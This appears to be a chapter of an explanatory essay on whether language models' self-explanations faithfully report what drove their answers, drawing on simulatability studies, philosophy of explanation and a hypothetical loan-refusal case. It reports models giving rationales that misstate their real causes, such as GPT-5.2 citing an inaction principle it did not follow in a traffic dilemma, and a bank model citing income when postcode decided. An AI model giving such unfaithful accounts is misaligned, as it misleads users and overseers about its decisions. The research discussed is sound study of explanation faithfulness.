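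This is close to an inserted-hint test, with position as the hint. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked for their reasons often rely on shared ideas about what usually causes such choices. Their explanation resembles what Lindsey and colleagues say about addition. Shoppers know that people choose stockings for their quality, just as Claude learned from its training text that people add by carrying.

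Petter Johansson and colleagues went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had never made. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. A man who had chosen a dark-haired woman might say he liked blondes. The researchers called this choice blindness. In interviews afterwards, 84 percent of the people they had fooled said they would have noticed such a switch.

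Opus 4.1 did something similar when it explained why bread had come to mind. In both cases, someone changed the evidence about an earlier choice, and the speaker then gave a reason for a choice they had not made.

People sincerely give false rationales, so a model's false rationale need not be a lie. The comparison with people also suggests that we don't normally get a complete and accurate account of causes from anyone. But it doesn't make the rationales any more accurate. A shopper who praises the fabric has not told us why she took the right-hand pair, even if most other shoppers say the same thing.

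The comparison between people and models also has limits. Wilson later admitted that the 1977 claims went too far. People often know things about their decisions that an observer doesn't, such as what they were trying to do or what happened the last time they tried it. They also have long experience judging when to believe what others say about their reasons, but much less experience judging models' explanations.

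Researchers can, however, ask a model the same question with and without the hint, as often as they like, so they have less need to rely on its self-explanation. They can't test a shopper's explanation this way, because they can't have her choose again from reordered stockings with no memory of the first time.

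## Does a self-explanation help predict what the model will do?

Unlike a researcher, a doctor who uses a model usually gets one diagnosis and one explanation. She may want to predict the model's diagnosis for her next patient, and the explanation should help if it contains true information about how the model produces its diagnoses. Suppose the model diagnoses a 62-year-old man with heart disease, and the explanation gives his age as the main reason. The doctor should expect a different diagnosis for a 40-year-old man who is otherwise the same. If the model gives the younger man the same diagnosis, she has reason to doubt that age mattered so much.

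Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do on other inputs. To test it, researchers give an observer the explanation and ask for predictions about new inputs, much as a teacher might check whether a student understands the seasons by asking about Sydney. The test doesn't require planting a hint or examining the model's internals.

### Measuring the gain

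An observer can often predict a model's answer without any explanation, because she knows the subject or assumes that similar questions will get similar answers. So the test has to compare her accuracy with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

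Suppose observers predict 70 percent of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 80 percent with them. The score is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or one third, because the explanations removed a third of the observers' errors. Observers who improve from 90 to 95 percent gain five points, but they make half as many errors, so their score is one half. A score of 1 means the observers predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, and a score of 0 means the explanations didn't help. A negative score means the observers did worse with the explanations than without them.

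### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They built 7,000 pairs of questions from seven public datasets. Six of these contain records of real or realistic cases, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may be about to quit, and the seventh contains moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. The test had four steps:

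1. The model answers the first question in a pair and explains its answer.
2. Another model, the predictor, reads the first question and the answer, and predicts how the model will answer the second question.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The model answers the second question.

Five different models served as predictors. On average, they predicted all 18 models better with explanations than without, and the normalized gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. These are some of the results:

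| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 0.6B** | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| **Qwen 3 32B** | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The two Qwen models differ mainly in size, and the gain rose steadily with size across that family. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no such trend. All 18 models date from 2025, and those three companies have since released newer ones, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

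For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues could also compare the explanations written for users with the chains of thought. The explanations helped the predictors more, although the chains were more than five times as long. In Young's hint tests, by contrast, chains of thought were much more likely than final answers to contain signs of the hint. A chain may contain more of the relevant information but make it harder to find among hundreds of other words.

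The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Their explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by about 12 points when the models reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when they reported low confidence. Yet only 57 percent of the high-confidence answers were correct, compared with 68 percent of the low-confidence ones. So an explanation can help people predict fairly well how a model will judge patients, even if the model judges them badly.

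### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second question wrong after reading them. The label is a little harsh, because this count can include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway, but it clearly fits some of the explanations.

One of the moral dilemmas involved a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the men and the women. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of questions.

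In both versions, GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died. A preference for saving women would account for both choices, while the principle of inaction accounts for only one. We have only one answer to each version, so we can't rule out that GPT-5.2 answers such questions inconsistently. Either way, its explanation misrepresented what its choice depended on.

Apart from this example, little in the data suggests that models hide socially sensitive reasons. When the task was to predict someone's income, explanations were more often highly misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. In the breast cancer data, the detail most associated with highly misleading explanations was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting complicated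 judgments into words.

### Explanations by another model

Any sensible argument for an answer might help a predictor, regardless of its source, so a good gain doesn't show that a model has special information about itself. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the first question.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet's cited a combination of factors, including her low salary, junior position and age. In the second question, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay. All five predictors got this answer right when given GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when given Sonnet's.

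Across the whole comparison, self-explanations beat the substitutes in every family, but not by much:

| Model family | Gain from self-explanations | Gain from another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3** | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| **Gemma 3** | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| **GPT-5** | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| **Claude 4.5** | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| **Gemini 3** | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

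(Some differences don't match the rounded figures exactly.) Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. Some of the advantage could come from the chain of thought, which a model can read when it explains itself. But the Gemma models, which don't write one before answering, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest. This fits the results of the introspection experiments.

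The table also shows that another model's explanation provided roughly nine tenths of the gain. Self-explanations raised accuracy by only about half a point to just over one point more. So most of what helped the predictors was a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer, which another model could supply without access to the first model's workings. Such an account still helps a person predict the model, but it is a weak basis for treating self-explanations as reports of the model's workings.

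### What people get from the explanations

The predictors in this study were language models, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and the answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), then predicted how the robot would answer a follow-up question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might have a follow-up about a sports car. The volunteers made predictions with and without the robot's explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

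When people had the explanation, their average confidence in their predictions of what the robot would do rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. That is a normalized gain of about 5 percent, and with around 700 predictions in each condition, it may be due to chance. Part of the increase in confidence may have come from having more to read, as it did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

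The volunteers' written reasons show when an explanation helps. Volunteers predicted well when the explanation gave a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned a programme that gives eligible American students free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer inferred from this how the model would answer a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't address the detail that had changed. Some led people away from a correct guess. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly used this to predict an answer about police officers.

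Language models that made the same kind of prediction improved far more, by about 30 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These figures are hard to compare with the human ones, because on one type of question the weaker judge was right only 40.5 percent of the time without explanations. That is worse than tossing a coin, presumably because the judge could decline to guess and many of its errors were refusals. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched the people's only about 60 percent of the time. This low agreement is a reason for caution about the results of Mayne and colleagues, because a human reader may miss information that a language model can extract from an explanation.

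Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and models, but their evidence about people is thin and comes from old models. They tested explanations from GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3, which have also had several successors. Better explanations might help people more, but nothing in the study suggests that they would make people's confidence match their accuracy again.

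People can have the same trouble with explanations that no language model wrote. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers to study a program that estimated the risk that borrowers would not repay their loans. A method called SHAP explained each estimate by showing how much each of the borrower's details raised or lowered it from the average. The average risk was 32 percent, for example, and having three or more dependents might lower one borrower's estimate by 7 points. SHAP calculates these amounts from the program's behaviour, so a reason can't appear just because it sounds good, but the amounts hide how the details interact.

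Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. The online group went through these:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| **After seeing the estimates alone** | 4.33 |
| **After exploring the explanations** | 4.75 |
| **After writing down how the program works** | 4.61 |
| **After predicting eight of its answers** | 4.63 |
| **After seeing how many they got right** | 3.64 |

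A rating of 4 meant that they thought they understood which details mattered most. But on average they predicted only 2.66 of the eight answers correctly, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. The supervised group did slightly better, with 2.85. One participant had worked out that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, but had not noticed that other details, such as the borrower's gender, also affected the estimate.

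Chromik and colleagues connect these results to the illusion of explanatory depth. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly changed while they were making predictions, so using that understanding was not enough to show them how little they had. They needed to see the right answers. After that, the online group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Nobody made predictions before seeing the explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. It does show that feeling able to predict what a program will do is a poor sign of being able to.

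### Asking a model to change its own answer

A model can also explain an answer by showing what would have changed it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of this kind. Each model first classified a text, such as a film review as positive or negative. It then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. The edit counted as faithful if the answer changed.

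Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also more often edited words that people had marked as important.

In one version of the task, the model had to name the key reasons for its answer before editing the text. Its edits were then smaller and more closely matched the words people had marked, but they flipped the answer less often. So asking for reasons made the explanations more plausible and less faithful.

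Predicting the effect of an edit is a demanding test because the model has to make its prediction before anyone checks the result, but it doesn't necessarily test self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "gripping" in a review would change how almost any competent reader judged it, so a model can succeed using only its general knowledge of English. To find out whether the model knows something about itself, researchers would have to test whether other models' edits flip its answers equally often, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations. The study used LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models from 2024, and both families now have newer versions.

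### Right predictions from the wrong cause

An explanation can help someone predict a model without naming what caused its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 would lead a reader to expect that it gets 75 for 47 + 28. The reader would be right, because carrying gives the same totals as the pathways the researchers found. The explanation would earn no normalized gain, since most people could predict the answer without it. A harder case to catch would be a program that refuses loans because of where people live but cites low income as the reason. If poor applicants mostly live in certain districts, someone who believes the explanation will usually predict the program correctly.

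We could show that this explanation is false by asking about a rich applicant from a poor district. The pairs of cases that Mayne and colleagues used offer some protection against false explanations, because the two cases in a pair differ in so few details that a false reason will often lead to a wrong prediction. But they took the cases from existing data, which may include few people whose details separate two related causes. Realistic cases make the test more relevant to ordinary use but less effective at separating such causes.

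An explanation might even help without giving any information about causes. Without explanations, the predictors in the study often expected the model to change its answer when it didn't. One predictor, Qwen3-32B, made this mistake in 38.8 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced that to 20.4 percent. If the answer stayed the same in 67 of every 100 pairs, explanations would have prevented about 12 of these mistakes per 100 pairs, which would match the predictor's whole gain of 11.9 points.

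There are two ways to interpret this. One is that a good explanation tells the predictor which details matter, so it can work out that changing the others won't change the answer. The other is that reading an argument for an answer makes the predictor more likely to repeat that answer. The success of the substitute explanations is compatible with both. But Hong and Roth found that language models usually became less likely to repeat the original answer after reading an explanation, so explanations don't always work by making the predictor more likely to repeat it.

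A stricter test would require the explanation to name the cause. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to judge Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Researchers add the word "secretly" and see whether the judgment changes. A faithful explanation must mention the secrecy if the judgment changes and leave it out otherwise. Like the hint tests, this checks only one known influence. A simulatability test covers any details that differ between the questions, including ones nobody planted, but it checks for the cause only indirectly.

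The objection does limit what a good score can show. Correct predictions across many varied questions are evidence that an explanation is right about how the model's answers depend on its input, but they can't show that it is right about the steps in between. This may be enough for the doctor, who wants to know why the model judged one patient differently from another. The philosophers who explain causes through what-if questions would count that as the right sort of information. But correct predictions aren't enough for someone who asks what steps Claude took to add two numbers.

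### Choosing the related questions

The score also depends on which questions the researchers ask. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the average gain was 42.8 percent on the diabetes data but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4 percent on the dilemmas, meaning that predictors did considerably worse with its explanations than without them. The two models tested on questions about social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver was incompetent, also had low gains, of 2.9 and 9.4 percent.

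If the second question is too different from the first, the test no longer measures how faithful the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues take an example from an earlier study, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer wouldn't need to include that. Consistent with this, the gain for Qwen3-32B shrank as the paired cases became less alike.

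Hong and Roth tried seven ways of making follow-up questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the follow-up supplied extra facts, didn't change it when Llama 3.3 wrote the follow-up, and lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 did. These differences could easily be noise, since there were only 100 predictions of each type. But the questions clearly varied in difficulty. Without explanations, people got 82 percent right when the follow-up only swapped a word, such as "all" for "some", which left little room for improvement, and 36 percent right when it reversed an assumption.

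No choice of questions is neutral, so a single average can't establish whether a model's explanations are faithful. It makes more sense to choose questions close to the intended use and report the results separately. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's explanations should test them on cases like its own patients. It would learn little from how well the same model explains its answers about traffic accidents.

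### Models that don't give the same answer twice

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more general objection to tests that change a model's input and watch what happens. They argue that such tests rest on three assumptions from Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, which language models don't satisfy:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers and different explanations when it runs twice on the same input.
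- A model reasons similarly about similar inputs. But even a missing comma can alter a model's answer.
- Each part of the input contributes independently. But a model may judge the sentiment of a text even after someone has removed every word that expresses it, because it can fall back on what it learned in training.

They add that altered texts may look unnatural enough to make a model refuse to answer, or contain patterns that it can exploit.

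Some of these problems affect simulatability less than they affect other tests. Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from existing data rather than altering texts, and they let two details change together, so their test doesn't assume that details act independently. They also tried three wordings of the instructions with Qwen3-32B on three datasets, and the gain stayed between 26 and 30 percent, which is reassuring but is only a small check on one model. If a model gives the same answer after someone removes the words it cited as its reason, that is evidence against its explanation rather than a fault in the test, as Herrewijnen and colleagues allow.

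Randomness in a model's answers limits how well they can be predicted, but researchers can measure that limit. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times on each question to find their most common answers, then calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it always gave the most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would reach a normalized gain of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for predictions based on the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

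This randomness doesn't fully excuse the explanations. If a model would diagnose heart disease in six runs out of ten, a doctor who reads its explanation should learn that another run might not have diagnosed it. Mayne and colleagues write that they never saw a model report this.

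## Can an inaccurate rationale still explain?

A rationale that is inaccurate about how a model reached its answer may still be useful. It might show that the answer was good, simplify the truth in a helpful way, or help someone decide what to do next. A hypothetical loan refusal can test all three defences.

Nadia earns £24,000 a year and lives north of the river in her city. She asks her bank for a loan of £8,000. The bank leaves such decisions to a language model, which refuses her and writes that her income is too low. She complains, and the bank's engineers run her application again with a different income or address:

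| Income | Address | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| **£24,000** | North of the river (her own application) | Refused |
| **£30,000** | North | Refused |
| **£40,000** | North | Refused |
| **£24,000** | South | Approved |
| **£20,000** | South | Approved |

The model gives the same decision on repeated runs, so randomness doesn't explain the results. Changing the postcode changed the decision, but changing the income had no effect on it.

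When Nadia asks why the model refused her, she may want to know

- whether the bank had a good reason to refuse her;
- what made the model refuse her rather than approve her;
- what she would have to change to get the loan.

### Reasons that support the decision

People can justify a judgment without describing their neurons. A judge who dismisses a claim, for example, cites the statute and the evidence, and an appeal court decides whether these support the ruling. Even Sarkar, who denies that language models can explain themselves, notes that people rarely mention neurology when they explain their behaviour, and that their explanations still meet the needs of everyday conversation.

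By this standard, Nadia's rationale only has to give a good reason for refusing her the loan, and it doesn't have to describe the model's workings. If the bank's policy sets a minimum income of £25,000 for a loan of this size, her income is too low and the refusal is correct, whatever happened inside the model.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects a related argument that we should accept simple reasons from AI systems because we accept them from people without asking for a full account of the causes. The argument holds that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, which the paper denies.

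The main difficulty with this defence is that a reason can support a decision without being the reason anyone made it. Philosophers call the first kind of reason normative and the second motivating. A judge who takes a bribe and then cites the right statute gives a normative reason for her ruling but hides her motivating one. The ruling may be correct, but the losing side would still want to know about the bribe. Similarly, low income might justify refusing Nadia, but it doesn't explain why the model refused her when it would have approved her with an address south of the river.

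Even the justification is weak, because the model approves people south of the river who earn only £20,000. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of reasons to ask whether a language model that "explains" itself is really giving reasons. On this account, people who give a reason take on commitments, and they can lose their entitlement to what they said if it conflicts with their other commitments. A bank that tells Nadia her income of £24,000 is too low commits itself to refusing people south of the river with the same income.

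A loan officer who had given Nadia this reason would feel some pressure to apply it to the next applicant. The model normally has no access to Nadia's rationale when it processes another application, so that rationale does nothing to keep it consistent. The bank could commit to consistency itself by having an employee check each rationale against its policy and take responsibility for the decision. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, by Baum and colleagues, proposes a similar arrangement, in which a person stays involved in the decision and receives explanations that give reasons.

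### Whether a model has reasons of its own

Defenders of the rationale might go further and claim that low income was the model's own reason. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is a mistake to talk about AI systems this way. Graff is criticizing explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of opaque models, and considers two families of views about what it is to explain a decision by someone's reasons.

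On some views, a motivating reason is a state that causes a decision or disposes someone to make it. But people who act for a reason also take something to count in favour of what they do. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. A loan program may contain a number that rises as income falls without regarding low income as a reason to refuse anyone.

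On the other family of views, to explain a decision by someone's reasons is to show what seemed good about it to whoever made it. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thinks low income matters. The decision-maker must also have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff thinks opaque models and the methods for explaining them fail these conditions. Causal explanations suit such models better, and talk of reasons may lead users to rely on the models too much.

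Graff's argument concerns models that classify things and the methods people use to explain their classifications. Such a method might highlight Nadia's postcode, but unlike a language model, it can't discuss why postcodes should matter. If she asked why low income counts against her, the bank's language model could reply that people with little money to spare are more likely to miss payments. It might even add that it wants to protect her from debt.

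This makes a language model look much more like a decision-maker with reasons, but Graff requires the answers to be accurate. The evidence on their accuracy is mixed. GPT-4o could give fairly accurate descriptions of preferences that researchers had trained into it, but GPT-5.2 didn't stick to the principle of inaction it gave as its reason in the traffic dilemma.

Another difference is that a chain of thought can affect the answer as well as describe it. Suppose the model writes in its chain of thought that £24,000 is too little when it assesses Nadia's application, and that £24,000 is modest but enough when the same application comes from south of the river. Each chain might really lead to the decision that follows it, in which case low income would play some part in the model's decision to refuse Nadia. But the model would treat her income as a problem only because of where she lives,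 and someone genuinely concerned about income would not do that.

Language models therefore come closer than the systems in that paper to meeting the conditions in Graff's second family of views, at least when their answers about themselves are accurate and their behaviour is consistent. That doesn't settle whether they have the attitudes the first family requires. In Nadia's case, the rationale fails on either family of views. At best, she can learn from it whether the bank had a good reason to refuse her, but not what made the difference to the model's decision.

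### Idealisations and false stories

Someone could also defend an inaccurate rationale as an idealisation, like treating gas molecules as points. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods for explaining opaque models in this way. His main example is LIME, which explains a single decision as follows:

1. Take the case in question, such as Nadia's application.
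2. Make many altered copies of it and record the original model's decision on each.
3. Fit a simple linear equation to these decisions, giving the most weight to the copies that are most similar to the original.
4. Report which details matter most in the equation.

The five applications in Nadia's table are enough to show the idea. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let s be 1 for an address south of the river and 0 for one north of it. The equation that fits is

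decision = 0 × income + 1 × s

The language model's calculation is far more complicated than this equation, but the equation correctly shows that the postcode mattered and that income made no difference in these cases.

Critics say such explanations are only rationalisations. Fleisher reconstructs their argument in three premises: the simple model computes something different from the original, it sometimes gives a different output, and an explanation with both faults probably doesn't provide much understanding. He accepts the first two, since nobody would need the original if a simple model matched it perfectly.

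Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, make a stronger version of this charge, pointing out that an explanation fitted after the fact may not give the actual reasons for a prediction or have any causal connection with it. Doctors who receive one are likely to think they understand the model better when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". The explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels in a medical image may produce a very different explanation, even if experts see no reason for the difference.

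Fleisher replies that scientists learn a lot from models with the same two faults. A vampire bat that has fed will share blood with one that hasn't, and biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. The model assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. Both assumptions are wildly false, but they make it easier to see why sharing benefits the bats in the long run. LIME can be similarly useful. It showed that one program told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so the program's developers learned that it would make mistakes with other pictures.

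According to Fleisher, a deliberate distortion is more likely to be an idealisation if it simplifies the model, shows which factors don't matter, or focuses attention on the causes people want to know about. He admits that these signs can mislead, since anyone can make up a simple, false model. Nadia's rationale is simple and focuses on something she cares about, but it is a false story because it is wrong about what made the difference.

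In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) proposes ways to test for this kind of error and describes a real case. A Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplified the calculations but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Treating the molecules in a large drum of gas as points is also inaccurate, but it doesn't lead anyone to attribute the pressure to the wrong cause.

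One of Sullivan's tests, which she adapts from Strevens, is to remove whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the decision stays the same. If b is the original model, X is the full set of details and Y is any set of details that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then the explanation passes if

b(X − Y) = b(X)

Nadia's rationale implies that her postcode is irrelevant. If the form requires a postcode, the engineers can't test this by deleting hers, but they can replace it with one south of the river. The decision then changes, so the rationale fails. An explanation that attributed the decision to her postcode would imply that her income is irrelevant, and the decision stayed the same at every income the engineers tried.

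Fleisher allows idealisations to leave out some factors that do make a difference. The bat model, for instance, ignores the role of chance in reproduction because biologists want to isolate the benefits of sharing. So an idealisation only has to be right about the factors that made the difference someone is asking about. The bank could not defend its rationale as an idealisation that focuses on income, because none of the changes in income that the engineers tried affected the decision.

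Fleisher would probably agree. He considers a loan refusal and says that even a moral justification for it must be accurate. Telling an applicant that her income was too low is a genuine explanation of this kind only if the decision was based on her income. This also counts against the defence that a rationale need only support the decision.

Sullivan argues that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME are meant to idealise, not that they succeed. In one comparison she cites, even the best method matched the original model only about 85 percent of the time. In another study, researchers hid the most important feature from LIME's explanations, as a bank might do with postcodes. Fleisher accepts that different methods often give conflicting explanations and that successful uses may be rare for now. He claims only that no general principle prevents these methods from providing understanding.

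This claim is compatible with much of what Babic and colleagues say. A method can produce good explanations and still leave doctors unable to tell which ones are good. Scientists who use the ideal gas law usually know which of its assumptions are false, as Sullivan points out, but Nadia cannot tell that the statement about her income is misleading.

The defence is also weaker for a language model's rationale than for LIME, which at least fits its equation to the model's decisions. The bank's model can write "your income is too low" without anyone having tested whether a different income would change the decision. Its rationale might still be a good idealisation, but we would need further evidence, such as the engineers' tests, to show this.

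"The model refused you because you live north of the river" would be a good idealisation. It leaves out billions of calculations but correctly identifies what made the model refuse Nadia rather than approve her. It doesn't show that the bank had a good reason to refuse her, and it probably won't help her get the loan unless she is willing to move.

### Deciding and contesting

Nadia may care more about getting the loan than about how the model works. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. For example, a model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and let a doctor choose. Different models could also argue for different views. Sarkar similarly suggests that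 a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

If a person makes the decision, an argument can be useful whether or not it describes what caused the model's output. The doctor can check the evidence by examining the patient, and a loan officer could check Nadia's income against the bank's policy.

Even then, it matters why the model chose those arguments. Suppose it mentions low income when an applicant lives north of the river and a steady job when a similar applicant lives south of it. The officer could confirm that every statement is true and still refuse more people from the north. She would notice the problem only by comparing applications.

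Faithfulness matters even more when the model makes the decision and someone else has to respond to it. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They treat actionability as an additional requirement, since a faithful explanation can be too technical to use. Nadia's rationale is easy to use, but it would mislead her. She might work extra shifts for a year to raise her income to £30,000, only for the model to refuse her again.

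The rationale would also make it harder for her to contest the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues hope that self-explanations can help people challenge automated decisions, though they add that high-stakes systems without human supervision need stronger safeguards. Nadia might send payslips to prove she earns more than the bank thought. The bank could accept them, correct its records and still refuse her. She would have no reason to object to its use of her postcode, which might be much harder for the bank to defend.

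A false rationale could help Nadia if she learned a fact that cast doubt on it. For example, if a colleague with the same salary and debts got a loan while living south of the river, she could ask the bank why £24,000 was enough for him. The bank would have to withdraw its reason or explain the difference. The rationale would be useful as a public commitment, but only because she had found out about her colleague's loan.

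Advice about what to change can also be correct and still hide how the decision was made. Suppose the engineers found that the model approves people north of the river who earn at least £60,000. Telling Nadia to reach that income would correctly describe one way to get the loan, but it wouldn't reveal that people south of the river need no more than £20,000. Sullivan warns that such advice can conceal bias, especially when the most important factor is something a person can't change, such as race. She and Philippe Verreault-Julien have suggested presenting the advice as a recommendation so that nobody mistakes it for an explanation of the decision.

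Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that people who want a right to explanation are asking for something that may be impossible to extract from automated systems. Graff's argument supports Taylor's claim if these people want to know what the system took to justify its decision. But Nadia could learn what she needs to change without settling whether the model has reasons, because the bank can rerun her application with different details.

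Babic and colleagues recommend letting people do this themselves by requesting a model's output for different inputs. Nadia could enter a higher income and see that the decision stayed the same, then try another postcode and see it change. She would still need some idea of what to try, and she might miss a combination of details that mattered.

For some decisions, Babic and colleagues prefer a simple model whose rules people can inspect in advance, even if it is less accurate. Their example is deciding which patients with kidney damage get scarce dialysis machines, where fairness is a major concern. They think a more opaque model may be acceptable for detecting irregular heartbeats, where accuracy matters more than understanding.

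Their argument is mainly about health care, but a loan decision also raises questions of fairness. If the bank used a published rule based on income and existing debts, it could tell Nadia which part she had failed to meet. That part would be the reason for the refusal, so she would know what to change and what to dispute.
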